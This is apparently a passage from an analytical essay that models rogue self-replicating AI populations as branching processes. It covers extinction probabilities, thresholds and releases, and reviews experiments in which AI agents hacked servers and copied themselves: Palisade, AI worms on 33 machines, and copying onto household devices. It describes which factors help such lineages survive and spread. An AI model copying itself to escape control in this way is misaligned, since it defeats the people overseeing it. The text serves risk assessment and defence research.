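The slower-growing population would be much harder to stop, so defenders who judged the threat only by growth rate would worry about the wrong one. To bring its m down from 3 to 1, they would have to triple the death rate or prevent two-thirds of the copying. For the faster-growing population, with an m of 1.25, a 25% increase in the death rate or a 20% cut in copying would be enough.

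### An average is not a forecast

A population with m below 1 can still last for months. Ten thousand instances of the 45% agent, each making one attempt a day, would shrink but still have about one member left on average after six months. If persistence means having a descendant running after three months, this population would almost certainly persist.

An m above 1 can be just as misleading in the other direction. A group of 100 separate founders of the 5% agent's type would make 125 copies on average, but about 44 of them would die without making any, so the other 56 would average about 2.25 each. If a random half of the instances ran on servers where copying was impossible, and the rest succeeded at 10% of attempts instead of 5%, the average would be the same, but about 64 of the founders would leave no copies. The average would also stay the same if instances tended to die together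 instead of one by one.

Differences in size between lineages grow over time. In the example where one instance in ten makes twelve copies, a single founder has 6.2 descendants on average in the tenth generation, and Bovier and Kraut's formula gives a standard deviation of about 42. Most lineages have already ended by then, and a few large ones account for the whole average. *Branching Processes* notes that when some populations have died out, those that remain must be larger on average than N₀ × mⁿ.

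The average predicts population size much better when there are many independent founders. Bovier and Kraut prove that, as the number of founders grows, the size of generation n divided by the number of founders approaches mⁿ. With 10,000 founders in the same example, the standard deviation after ten generations is only about 7% of the average. But a rogue population might well start with a single instance. If m is above 1, that instance's descendants can last, but a lone founder with p = 0.05 and d = 0.04 still has a 44% chance of dying before it makes a copy.

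## The chance that a lineage dies out

Even when m is above 1, most founders' lines may die out. The 5% agent from the last section (p = 0.05, d = 0.04) makes 1.25 copies on average, but a line that starts with one such instance has an 80% chance of eventually dying out. Two agents with the same m can have very different extinction risks, because the risk also depends on how evenly the copies are spread among instances.

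### The generating function

Let q be the extinction probability, the chance that all descendants of one founder eventually die out. The line ends if the founder makes no copies, or makes one copy whose line ends, or makes two copies whose lines both end, and so on. Each copy's line has the same chance q of ending as the founder's, and in the simplest model the lines don't affect one another, so k lines all end with chance qᵏ. Adding up the possibilities gives

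q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

where pₖ is still the chance that an instance makes exactly k copies. Mathematicians write the right-hand side as a function of any number s between 0 and 1 and call it the generating function of the offspring distribution:

f(s) = p₀ + p₁s + p₂s² + p₃s³ + …

If each of an instance's copies independently has a chance s of some outcome, f(s) is the chance that all of them have it. A lineage dies out exactly when the lineages of all the first instance's copies die out, so the chance of extinction, q, satisfies q = f(q).

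One solution is always q = 1, because the chances pₖ add up to 1, but the true chance of dying out may be smaller. *Branching Processes* finds it by working through the generations. The chance that the line has ended by the first generation is p₀, the chance that the founder makes no copies. The chance that it has ended by the second is f(p₀), by the third f(f(p₀)), and so on. These chances rise towards q. Because f(s) never falls as s rises, they can't pass any solution of the equation, so they level off at the smallest one.

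Xia (2025), in *The Branching Process*, works through an invented example about hornets. Half of the queens leave no daughter queens, 30% leave one and 20% leave two, so m is 0.7 and f(s) = 0.5 + 0.3s + 0.2s². The chance that a queen's line has ended is 50% after one generation, 70% after two, 81% after three and 87% after four. The solutions of f(s) = s are 1 and 2.5, and the smaller is the chance that the line eventually dies out, so extinction is certain.

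The equation f(s) = s has a solution below 1 exactly when m is above 1. The slope of f at s = 1 is m, so if m is above 1, f(s) is less than s just below s = 1. At s = 0, f(s) is p₀, which is above 0 if instances can die without copying. So f(s) must equal s somewhere in between, and that value of s is q. If m is 1 or less, f(s) stays above s all the way to 1, unless every instance makes exactly one copy, in which case the population never changes size.

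The simplest kind of branching process is called a Galton–Watson process. Takashita (2026) applies it to an agent that spawns further agents and finds the sharp threshold the theory predicts. The paper, *Reachability, Not Observation*, is about containing computer systems.

### Galton and Watson's mistake

In *Extinction of Families* (1874), Watson and Galton wrongly concluded that every surname eventually disappears, even when the male population grows without limit. Watson had the right equation for the probability of extinction in Galton's surname problem, but he noticed that 1 was a solution and didn't look for a smaller one.

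They thought the result was obvious anyway, since a lost surname never comes back and every generation brings another chance of loss. But those chances can shrink so fast that they never add up to certainty. In a growing population, a surname that is fragile with one bearer is almost safe with a thousand.

Watson and Galton could have spotted the error in one of their own examples, where they supposed that about 24% of men have no sons who reach adulthood, 40% have one, 26% have two and the rest have three to five. The average is 1.25 sons, the same as the 5% agent's m. They calculated that, of every 1,000 surnames, 237 would vanish in the first generation but only 6 in the tenth, bringing the total lost to 533. If they had continued, they would have found the total levelling off at about 553, with the other 447 surnames lasting indefinitely.

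Jagers recounts in *Some Notes on the History of Branching Processes, from my Perspective* how long it took to correct this error. The French statistician Bienaymé had already stated the correct result in 1845, and Cournot published a proof two years later, but few people seem to have noticed. Pontus Fahlbeck, a Swedish scholar of the nobility, saw that Galton's conclusion contradicted his own finding that nothing forces families to die out. He decided that both arguments were right and that mathematics has no power over reality. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane got the theorem basically right in the 1920s, and Steffensen published a fully correct version in 1930.

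### Nine failures in ten

The agent that makes twelve copies one time in ten, and otherwise none, has the generating function

f(s) = 0.9 + 0.1s¹².

The chance that a founder's line has died out is 90% after one generation, 92.8% after two, 94.1% after three and 96.2% after ten. It levels off at q ≈ 0.966, so about 3.4% of founders start lines that last indefinitely. Most of the risk is the founder's own 90% chance of failing to copy.

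The 3.4% chance of survival is for a single founder. If 100 people each release one such agent, and the agents fail independently, the chance that every line dies out is 0.966¹⁰⁰, or about 3%, so at least one line survives about 97% of the time. With 21 founders, the chance that at least one line survives is already above 50%.

For this agent, it can be true that nine in ten instances fail, that a given release will almost certainly die out, and that a population will probably establish itself after enough releases. Thirty releases would all die out about a third of the time, and someone who watched that happen might reasonably but mistakenly think the agent harmless.

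### Same average, different odds

Other agents with the same mean offspring number as the twelve-copy agent, 1.2, do much better.

In the birth-death model, instances copy themselves and die at constant rates, so the odds that an instance's next event is a copy rather than its death stay the same throughout its life. The number of copies it makes before dying therefore follows a geometric distribution. If the mean is 1.2 copies, about 45% of instances make none, and a founder's line survives about 17% of the time.

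Suppose instead that every instance runs for the same length of time, perhaps because each server lease lasts 30 days, and copies itself at a constant rate throughout. The number of copies then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events over a fixed period. Only 30% of instances now make no copies, and a founder's lineage survives about 31% of the time. These figures can differ from those in the birth-death model even when the average lifetime and copying rate are the same, because no instance stops early.

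At the extreme, if four in five instances made exactly one copy and the rest made two, the mean would still be 1.2, but the lineage could not die out.

| Copies per instance (mean 1.2) | Instances that make none | Founder's line survives | Founders needed for a 95% chance that a line survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve or none | 90% | 3.4% | 87 |
| Geometric (birth-death model) | 45% | 17% | 17 |
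| Poisson | 30% | 31% | 8 |
| One or two | 0% | 100% | 1 |

A standard approximation shows why. When m is only slightly above 1, the chance that a founder's line survives is roughly

2(m − 1)/variance,

where the variance measures how widely the number of copies differs between instances. It is 1.2 for the Poisson agent, 2.64 for the birth-death agent and almost 13 for the twelve-copy agent. For Poisson offspring just above the threshold the variance is about 1, so the chance is about 2(m − 1). Xia applies this to a new mutation that gives its carriers 1% more offspring than everyone else. The mutation is beneficial, but about 98% of the time it disappears.

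Epidemiologists used the same idea to explain superspreading, in which a few people cause most infections. *Replicating superspreader dynamics with compartmental models* recounts that Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005) popularised a branching process in which each infected person has their own expected number of onward infections. A parameter k is smaller when these expected numbers vary more. For a given average, a smaller k makes outbreaks rarer but more explosive. In recent outbreaks of SARS, MERS and Ebola, fewer than 20% of cases accounted for more than 80% of transmission.

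Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* used the numbers of imported and local cases in each country to estimate k at about 0.1, which would mean that roughly 10% of infected people caused 80% of infections. With an average of 2.5 infections per case, the model implies that about 72% of cases infected nobody and that the chain of infections from a single imported case would have died out about 86% of the time. If infections followed a Poisson distribution with the same average, the chain would have died out about 11% of the time. In an AI population with m = 1.2 and the same k, a founder's line would survive about 3% of the time, much like the twelve-copy agent's.

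Human families also vary widely in size. Jagers says that under realistic patterns of reproduction in historic times, men had two sons on average, yet a man's male line had a 75% chance of dying out. With the same average, that chance would be 50% under a geometric distribution and about 20% under a Poisson distribution.

Nobody has measured the offspring distribution of a self-copying AI population outside a test, but there are reasons to expect it to be uneven. Instances could differ widely in how much money they have and in how easily they can find a server that allows copying, so a few lucky ones might make most of the copies.

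When copies are spread unevenly among agents, a line is less likely to survive but larger on average if it does. In later generations, surviving lines of twelve-copy agents are on average about 30 times the average size of all lines, including those that have ended. For the Poisson agent, the ratio is about three.

Unevenness can help defenders too. Defenders who stopped instances at random before they copied would have to stop one in six to bring the twelve-copy agent's m down to 1. If they could recognise the instances that were going to make twelve copies, they would have to stop only one in 60 of all instances. *Replicating superspreader dynamics with compartmental models* describes measures aimed at high-risk groups as exceedingly effective. Such measures require some visible sign, such as an unusually large bank balance, that an instance is about to copy itself many times, so they can't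 work if its success is pure luck.

### More founders, better odds

The birth-death model is especially convenient because its extinction probability has a simple formula. The next thing that happens to a founder is its death, with chance μ/(λ + μ), or a copy, with chance λ/(λ + μ). After a copy there are two instances, and both of their lines must end for the whole line to end. So

q = μ/(λ + μ) + λ/(λ + μ) × q².

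The two solutions are 1 and μ/λ. If copying outpaces loss, μ/λ is the smaller, so

q = μ/λ = 1/m.

For an agent that can die only while trying to copy, this equals d/p. The agent that succeeds at 5% of its attempts and dies at 4% has q = 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, and so does the agent in the last section that succeeded at 50% and died at 40%. Harmless failures change how long a line takes to die out or become established, but not its chance of dying out.

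With N independent founders, the chance that every line ends is

(μ/λ)ᴺ,

a rule that Allen, in *Continuous-Time Birth and Death Processes*, gives along with many others for such models. If one person releases the 5% agent, its line survives 20% of the time. With five founders, at least one line survives 67% of the time, with ten 89%, and with twenty almost 99%.

The same rule applies at any later moment, with N as the number of instances then running. A line that has grown to 20 instances has the same chance of dying out as a population that started with 20 founders. With Poisson offspring and an m of only 1.1, Xia calculates that a single founder's line dies out 82% of the time, but a line that reaches 100 members has about four chances in a billion of dying out by chance alone.

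If the lineages of N founders each die out independently with probability q, the chance that all of them die out is qᴺ. Only members that can start their own lineages count towards N. Xia gives the example of a bee colony with 1,000 members but only one reproducing queen, where the colony's extinction risk is q rather than q¹⁰⁰⁰. The same is true of a thousand AI instances that all depend on one controller to start new ones. The formula also doesn't apply if founders share a flaw or are shut down together, because they then don't fail independently.

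Invasive hornets show how much both m and the shape of the distribution matter. According to Xia, a queen of the yellow-legged Asian hornet leaves an average of 3.9 reproducing daughters in France, where she has one main competitor, and 1.3 in South Korea, where she has many. If the number of daughters follows a Poisson distribution, a lone queen's line would die out about 2% of the time in France and 58% in South Korea. If the distribution were geometric, the figures would be about 26% and 77%. Xia says the data are too sparse to establish the distribution.

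### When lines die out

A line above the threshold is in most danger while it is small, so if it is going to die out it usually does so early. For one founder in the birth-death model, Novozhilov, Karev and Koonin, in *Biological applications of the theory of birth-and-death processes*, give the chance that the line has ended by time t as

μ(g − 1)/(λg − μ), where g = e^((λ − μ)t).

Here g is the factor by which the average population has grown by then. With N founders, the chance that all their lines have ended is this expression raised to the power N.

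Suppose each instance dies at a rate of one per day and copies itself at a rate of 1.25 per day. These are almost exactly the rates for the 5% agent at one attempt an hour, which lives for 25 hours on average. Of all founders' lines, 47% die out within one day, 68% within three days, 74% within five, 78.6% within ten and 80% eventually. About 98% of all extinctions therefore happen within the first ten days.

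Lines that survive ten days have 57 instances on average, and about 93% of these lines will last indefinitely. By then defenders would have missed the early period when a line could easily die out by chance.

From the start, lines that die out look different from those that survive. *Heterogeneous network epidemics* explains that the cases of a growing branching process that end in extinction behave exactly like a shrinking process. In the birth-death model, the birth and death rates swap. The 80% of lines that fail therefore look like lines from an agent that copies itself at a rate of 1 per day and dies at a rate of 1.25 per day, and they disappear about as quickly.

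It takes longer to tell whether a line will survive when the copying rate is nearer the threshold. At 1.01 copies per day, about 99% of founders' lines eventually die out, and 98% of those extinctions happen within about 40 days, compared with ten days at 1.25 copies per day.

A line can last ten days even if the agent is below the threshold. If the agent made only 0.9 copies per day, a founder's line would have about a 5% chance of lasting that long. In 100 independent releases of this agent, an observer should expect five or six lines to be still running on the tenth day, though all of them would eventually die out. To judge whether a long-lived line is a sign of danger, an observer needs to know how many other lines failed.

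At exactly m = 1, extinction is certain but can take a long time. If each instance averages one copy and one death per day, a founder's line has about a 9% chance of lasting ten days and a 1% chance of lasting 100. The average across all lines, including extinct ones, stays at one instance, so the few lines that last 100 days average about 100 instances each. Novozhilov and colleagues use this case to show that averages can mislead, because a model that tracked only the average would predict a constant population forever.

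### Doomed populations

Suppose an agent is below the threshold because each instance dies at a rate of one per day but copies itself at a rate of only 0.9 per day. A lineage that starts with one instance lasts about 2.6 days on average. One that starts with 1,000 lasts about 52 days, even though its average size falls by about 10% a day.

The population lasts until the last of its 1,000 separate lines has ended. Most of those lines end within a few days, but among so many there will nearly always be some lucky ones. This is why Jagers, Klebaner and Sagitov (2007), in *Markovian Paths to Extinction*, needed extreme-value theory, the mathematics of record floods and other unusually large events, to describe how big shrinking populations die out. For a large population of N instances, the average time to extinction is approximately

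(ln(N(1 − λ/μ)) + 0.58)/(μ − λ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With N = 1,000, this gives the 52 days in the example. Chance still matters a good deal, and nine such populations in ten would last somewhere between 35 and 76 days.

Because the formula contains a logarithm, extra instances delay extinction only slightly. Doubling the population from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only about a week. A million instances would last about 121 days, little more than twice as long as a thousand. *Evolution and the duration of a doomed population* expresses the same relationship as a probability. The chance that a uniform population has died out by a given time is the chance that one founder's line has died out by then, raised to the power of the starting population size.

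Extinction times scale with how long instances live. If an average instance ran for a month instead of a day, and made 0.9 copies in that month, the population of 1,000 would last more than four years. It would be certain to die out eventually, but that might not reassure the people who had to deal with it in the meantime.

Defenders can make the population die out much sooner by raising the death rate. In the original example, raising it from 1 to 1.1 per day would double the gap between the death and copying rates, and the population would last about 29 days instead of 52.

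### Populations that people keep restarting

All these calculations assume that nobody releases more agents. If people keep releasing them, a population below the threshold may never disappear for long. Ecologists call such arrivals immigration, and the models assume they occur at a steady average rate, regardless of how many instances are already running.

Take the same agent, with 0.9 copies and one death per instance per day, and suppose that people release two new instances a day. Allen's formula for the average size settles at

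releases per day/(μ − λ) = 2/0.1 = 20 instances.

Each release starts a lineage that averages ten instances in total, counting the founder. Each instance runs for a day on average, so a release adds an average of ten days of running time, and two releases a day keep about 20 instances running. If the agents couldn't copy themselves, the same releases would keep only about two running.

The population fluctuates widely around that average, with a standard deviation of about 14. *A multispecies birth-death-immigration process and its diffusion approximation* (2014) derives the full distribution of sizes, which approaches a steady state only if λ is below μ. In this example the population would be empty about 0.6% of the time, or roughly two days a year, and the next release would restart it each time.

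A population is self-sustaining if it can last without further releases, which requires an m above 1. The population of 20 is not self-sustaining, because it depends on people to reseed it. If the releases stopped when there were 20 instances, the last one would die about 16 days later on average. Both kinds of population meet the definition of persistence if the releases continue, but they call for different responses. Halving the number of releases halves the average size of a reseeded population, and ending the releases causes it to die out. Ending them has little effect on a self-sustaining population once it has grown beyond a handful of instances.

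A headcount alone may not show whether a population sustains itself or depends on people releasing new instances. Knowing that most new instances are copies doesn't help much either. In the population of 20, copying adds 18 instances a day and people add two, so copying accounts for 90% of additions, but the population would die out without the other 10%. In any reseeded population whose average size is steady, the share of new instances that come from copying equals m. Investigators who can tell copies from releases can therefore estimate m without following any instance through its whole life. Epidemiologists have an easier version of the same task when they separate local cases of a disease from imported ones.

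Above the threshold, repeated releases have a different effect, because each one gives the agent another chance to found a lasting line. If someone released one twelve-copy agent every day, each would have a 3.4% chance of doing so, and the first success would come after about a month on average. Two releases a day of the 5% agent would produce a lasting line in two or three days. The low chance of success therefore protects people from an agent that is released once or twice, but not from one that many people can download and are willing to try.

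## What experiments show about copying and loss rates

In experiments since 2025, the share of attempts in which AI agents set up working copies has ranged from zero to four-fifths, depending on the model and how much help the agents had. The experiments provide much less evidence about loss. None measured how long copies last on defended machines, so m, the average number of copies an instance makes before it dies, is still unknown for any real system.

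### From separate skills to complete copies

Early tests looked at the skills that copying requires. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources and model weights, installing a model on a new machine and keeping it there for a long time. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many tasks, but Black and colleagues concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication.

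*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the Palisade paper, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 families. But it had ten attempts at each task, with no penalty for failure. If attempts are independent, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts corresponds to about 7% per attempt. Multiplying the scores together doesn't give p, the chance that one copying attempt succeeds, because a copy needs every step to work in the same run, and a step done badly can make the next one harder.

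By March 2025, 11 of the 32 AI systems in another set of tests had copied themselves without human help, so p was above zero for those eleven. Little can be inferred about a population from this count, because it includes agents that succeed once in twenty attempts as well as those that succeed nearly every time. Agents in the early tests also started with access to the machine they were copying to. With that advantage, the open model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded 70% of the time, according to the Palisade researchers.

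### Success rates by model

The Palisade experiments of May 2026 removed that advantage. Each agent had to gain access to a deliberately vulnerable test server and then install a working model on it. The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments, and the table gives the results for the first server. They excluded runs in which the model refused the task, but the last column includes them as failures.

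| Model in charge | Model it copied | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
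| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

For a lineage whose founder accepted its instructions, the right p is probably nearer the figure that excludes refusals (19% for Qwen3.5-122B) than the one that counts them as failures (7%). Refusals seem to belong in p because a refusal is a harmless failure if the instance can try again later. But copies in these tests received the same instructions as their parents, so such a lineage would probably meet fewer refusals than the average run did.

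The samples are small. Nine successes in 47 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 33%, and 16 in 48 with a rate of about 22% to 48%, so it isn't clear that the smaller Qwen model is better at this.

The highest rate in the table, 81%, is for Claude Opus 4.6 installing Qwen3.5-122B rather than itself, because Claude's weights stay on company servers. The next generation would have to come from that Qwen model, which succeeded in 19% of its own attempts. A lineage started by Claude would therefore have the 81% rate only for its first generation and Qwen's rate after that.

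A run also counted as a success once the new model answered requests, whether or not it could make a further copy, which is a weaker standard than a birth. In a stricter version, the agent that set up the copy also had to start it on the next copying attempt without help. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 such runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16, or about 6% each.

The researchers completed one unaided chain. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada, and it and its descendants copied themselves to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working. One completed chain is good evidence of speed but little evidence of how likely a chain is to succeed. For the larger Qwen model, which succeeded at 19%, 9% and 6% of its attempts on successive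 servers, a three-step chain with one attempt per step would succeed about once in a thousand tries. If failures were harmless and the instances kept trying, the chain would nearly always finish eventually.

These runs can't show whether failures would be harmless, because the researchers restored the same starting conditions each time, so a failed attempt had no effect on the next one. The success rates estimate p, and the remainder estimates only the sum of h and d, the chances of a harmless and a fatal failure.

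Defenders might notice an instance copying itself and shut it down just after it has produced a child. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* pointed out that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. The simple model leaves out this outcome because it assumes that an instance returns to its original state after a successful copy.

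### A population on 33 machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports how populations of AI worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, grew from a single agent. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started one agent on an isolated test network of 33 virtual machines and left it alone for seven days. On average, the agents gained full control of 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest line of descent averaged about five generations and reached seven in two runs. The researchers checked the machines directly, because an agent that can change its own code may leave unreliable logs.

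Agents gained full access in 44% of attempts, and 88% of those successes led to a running copy. The population still spread because other instances retried the machines where earlier attempts had failed, often with a different approach. Success rates varied between machines. Agents gained full access in 13 of 27, 13 of 23 and 15 of 17 attempts on three machines that tested whether they could use information published after their model's training.

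The Palisade agents had the opposite difficulty. Qwen3.5-122B gained full access in 64% of its runs, but fewer than a third of those ended with a working copy. The difference arose partly because Guan and colleagues gave their agents ready-made copying tools, after finding that agents without them kept making mistakes. So p depends on the software around a model as well as on the model, and a developer could raise it considerably without any training.

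Copies in the main runs didn't have to set up their own model, because the researchers ran the models on a shared pool of GPUs to save hardware. These copies still count as births, like the second BobClaw, because they could make more copies. In a separate test on machines with their own GPUs, the agents also had to get the model running, and 22 of 32 attempts succeeded (68.8%). With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 82%.

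The test network was also unusually easy to spread through. Every machine had at least one exploitable weakness, and none had antivirus software, an active firewall or intrusion detection. Guan and colleagues chose these conditions to study how well the agents could reason about each machine. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable and the agents couldn't tell which, nine-tenths of their attempts could not succeed, and p would fall by about a factor of ten.

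Growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed. A branching process with constant rates would have grown exponentially, so the average instance must have made fewer copies per day as the population grew, partly because a network of 33 machines soon runs out of machines that are easy to copy to.

Estimating m properly from such a run requires following instances until they die. Dividing copies by instances gives 20.4 copies for 21.4 instances, counting the founder, or 0.95 each, but this isn't evidence that the population is just below the threshold. Every instance except the founder is a copy, so the ratio is just below 1 for any lineage with a single founder, however fast it grows. Most of the instances were also still running when the experiment ended and might have made more copies.

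The run gives a better idea of the birth rate. If each machine ran one instance and the number of instances rose in a straight line from 1 to 21.4 over seven days, they ran for a total of about 78 days. They made 20.4 copies in that time, or 0.26 per instance per day. Growth slowed towards the end, so the total running time must have been longer and the average rate slightly lower. At 0.26 copies a day, an instance would have to last about four days to replace itself. Copying was faster early on, when a handful of instances made about three new copies a day. A population is most likely to die out by chance when it is that small, so the faster copying could have let a young lineage survive a higher death rate than the seven-day average suggests.

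### How many deaths could it afford?

Multiplying the two success rates from the main runs gives

p ≈ 0.44 × 0.88 ≈ 0.39.

If instances die only while trying to copy, d must be below 0.39 for the population to grow on average. Guan and colleagues didn't measure d, and could hardly have done so on a network with no defenders.

About 61% of attempts failed, but the success rate doesn't measure how many of those failures would be fatal, and a founder's chance of leaving a lasting line depends on that share. If one failure in ten were fatal, d would be about 0.06 and m about 6.3, and the line would die out only about 16% of the time. If half were fatal, m would be about 1.26 and the line would die out 79% of the time. Extinction would be certain once about 63% of failures were fatal, and if all of them were, m would be 0.63.

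The figure of 0.39 is uncertain. The 88% is also the ratio of 20.4 machines to 23.1, so it may be the share of machines where copying eventually worked, including some that took several tries. In that case p would be lower than 0.39. The 44%, however, gives extra weight to difficult machines, because they account for more of the failed attempts. When the researchers weighted every machine equally, the rate of gaining full access was 52% to 55%, depending on the kind of weakness, so p would be nearer 0.47. For copies that also have to set up their own model, the separate test suggests a p of about 0.30 (0.44 × 0.69), if its attempts began once an agent already controlled the machine.

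These figures don't account for deaths between attempts. Suppose instances copied themselves at the average rate of 0.26 per day and never died while trying, but defenders removed each one after an average of ten days, the time that the Palisade paper gives for a typical company to detect an intrusion. Then m would be about 2.6. If defenders took three days instead, m would be about 0.8. The experiment's results are equally consistent with either removal time.

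### Eight machines and one controller

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (published 12 October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman warned that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across much cheaper hardware, such as household TV boxes and smart ovens. They thought such a population would be hard to shut down because nobody could switch it off centrally.

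The main experiment used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The researchers planted a program on one machine and gave it the task of finding the others and setting up a working model on each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The only open-weight model to complete the whole process was GLM-5.2, a fairly large model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. In the fifth it reached seven, according to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

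Across the five trials, the program spread to 34 of the 35 machines it could have reached. That 97% is a rate per machine, not an estimate of p, because an agent could have failed several times on a machine before succeeding. Estimating p would require the number of attempts.

It is also unclear whether these were copies at all. GLM-5.2 was too big for the imitation devices. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 directed the copying from a separate server, while the model installed on each device was the much smaller Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The devices had not shown that they could spread further without that server. The eight machines together were therefore arguably one instance with a growing number of parts, in which case the trial recorded no births.

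Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected similarly but more bluntly that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the researchers told them to spread, and that anyone could get into the machines without a password. He said the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site, raised similar objections. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

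Zhou and Freeman had admitted much of this. They called the result an upper bound because the devices required no login. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likewise describes simplified tests with some security steps removed. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The instruction to spread seems to me the weakest of Kurtzer's objections, since a person could give a real agent the same instruction. The separate controller is a much bigger problem for the claim.

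Two other experiments tested parts of the process on small models. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In the other, a 26-billion-parameter model ran across 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds. The Chinese article says the researchers divided this model among the boxes by hand.

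Spreading one instance over many devices could also make it fail sooner. Suppose each device had a 1% chance per day of being unplugged or failing for good. A single device would last about 100 days on average. If a model needed all 15 devices and had no spares, it would have a 14% chance per day of losing at least one, so it would last only about a week on average. Spare devices would help, but every copy would then need more hardware.

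On unfamiliar devices, the 9-billion-parameter model succeeded 45% of the time in the first generation and 61% to 84% of the time in later generations, which received notes from earlier ones. These generations were successive attempts. When an agent got stuck, the test software started a fresh one and handed over the notes, so every failure was harmless and even slightly useful. An agent alone on a device might leave no notes that anyone could find. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, reportedly didn't help, because the small model couldn't produce the right questions.

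Zhou and Freeman expected a real population on household devices to double every few days, but nobody has observed such a population growing. Their forecast also constrains only the difference between the birth and death rates. Doubling every three days requires λ − μ to be about 0.23 per day. If instances copy themselves 0.25 times a day and die at a rate of 0.02 per day, m is over 12 and a founder's line has only about an 8% chance of dying out. If they copy themselves 1.23 times a day and die at a rate of 1 per day, m is 1.23 and the chance of extinction is 81%. Only the second population would be easy to push below the threshold.

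They forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continued at the historical rate, but called this a rough estimate. Saxton tested a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap home computer. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control, and it tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist. The test illustrates how unreliable the smallest models still are, though his model was far smaller than those in the forecast.

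### Why a failed task is not a death

Agents tend to fail more often at longer tasks, and there is a simple model of this that looks very like a model of death. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those that a skilled person would need. If T is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

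(1/2)^(t/T).

An agent with a T of one hour would complete 71% of half-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. One explanation for this decline is that a long task consists of many small ones, and failing any of them means failing the whole task.

Ord based this on data from METR, a research group that tests AI agents, and the fit was decent but not exact. A constant failure rate implies that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, which is closer to a quarter. A ratio below a third would be expected if some tasks contain an obstacle the agent can't get past while others of the same length are easy for it. Later analyses with more flexible curves have also tended to find that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

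The Palisade results are also hard to explain with a constant failure rate. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6, released three months later, succeeded in 81%. Under that assumption, T would have had to grow about eightfold between the two releases. It seems more likely that the newer model got past one or two particular obstacles. Forecasts of p that rely on a smooth trend in task length could therefore miss sudden jumps.

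The model still helps explain why p can be so sensitive to T. If making a copy is a two-hour task, an agent with a T of 30 minutes succeeds 6% of the time. Doubling T to one hour raises that to 25%, and doubling it again to two hours raises the success rate to 50%. Tools that shorten the task have the same effect.

None of this measures μ, the death rate. An agent that fails a two-hour task is usually still running afterwards, so using its task failure rate as a death rate would treat every failure as fatal. The two rates are easy to confuse because an instance with a constant chance of dying per hour has a survival curve of the same form as the task success curve.

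Benchmarks can also underestimate loss rates, because they normally end when the task does. An instance can complete every task it attempts and then lose its server because a payment card expires, and a benchmark that ended with the last task would not record the loss.

### Tests that include losses

A rare test with losses built in comes from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), whose researchers examined self-replication under periodic termination. In such a test the experimenters choose the loss rate, so the number of copies made between terminations becomes the thing to measure. Suppose each instance makes b copies per round on average, and the experimenters then terminate a fraction c of all instances. The population grows on average if

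(1 + b)(1 − c) > 1,

or equivalently if b is more than c/(1 − c). When a fifth of instances die in each round, every four instances need to make more than one copy between them. When half die, each instance needs to make more than one, and when nine in ten die, more than nine.

That is a cleaner test of persistence than a count of successes, but it doesn't measure the loss rate outside the laboratory, and it may make survival look easier than it would be there. For example, if a copy takes two hours and every instance runs for exactly five, each has time to make two copies. If instances instead die at random after an average of five hours, about a third die before they finish the first.

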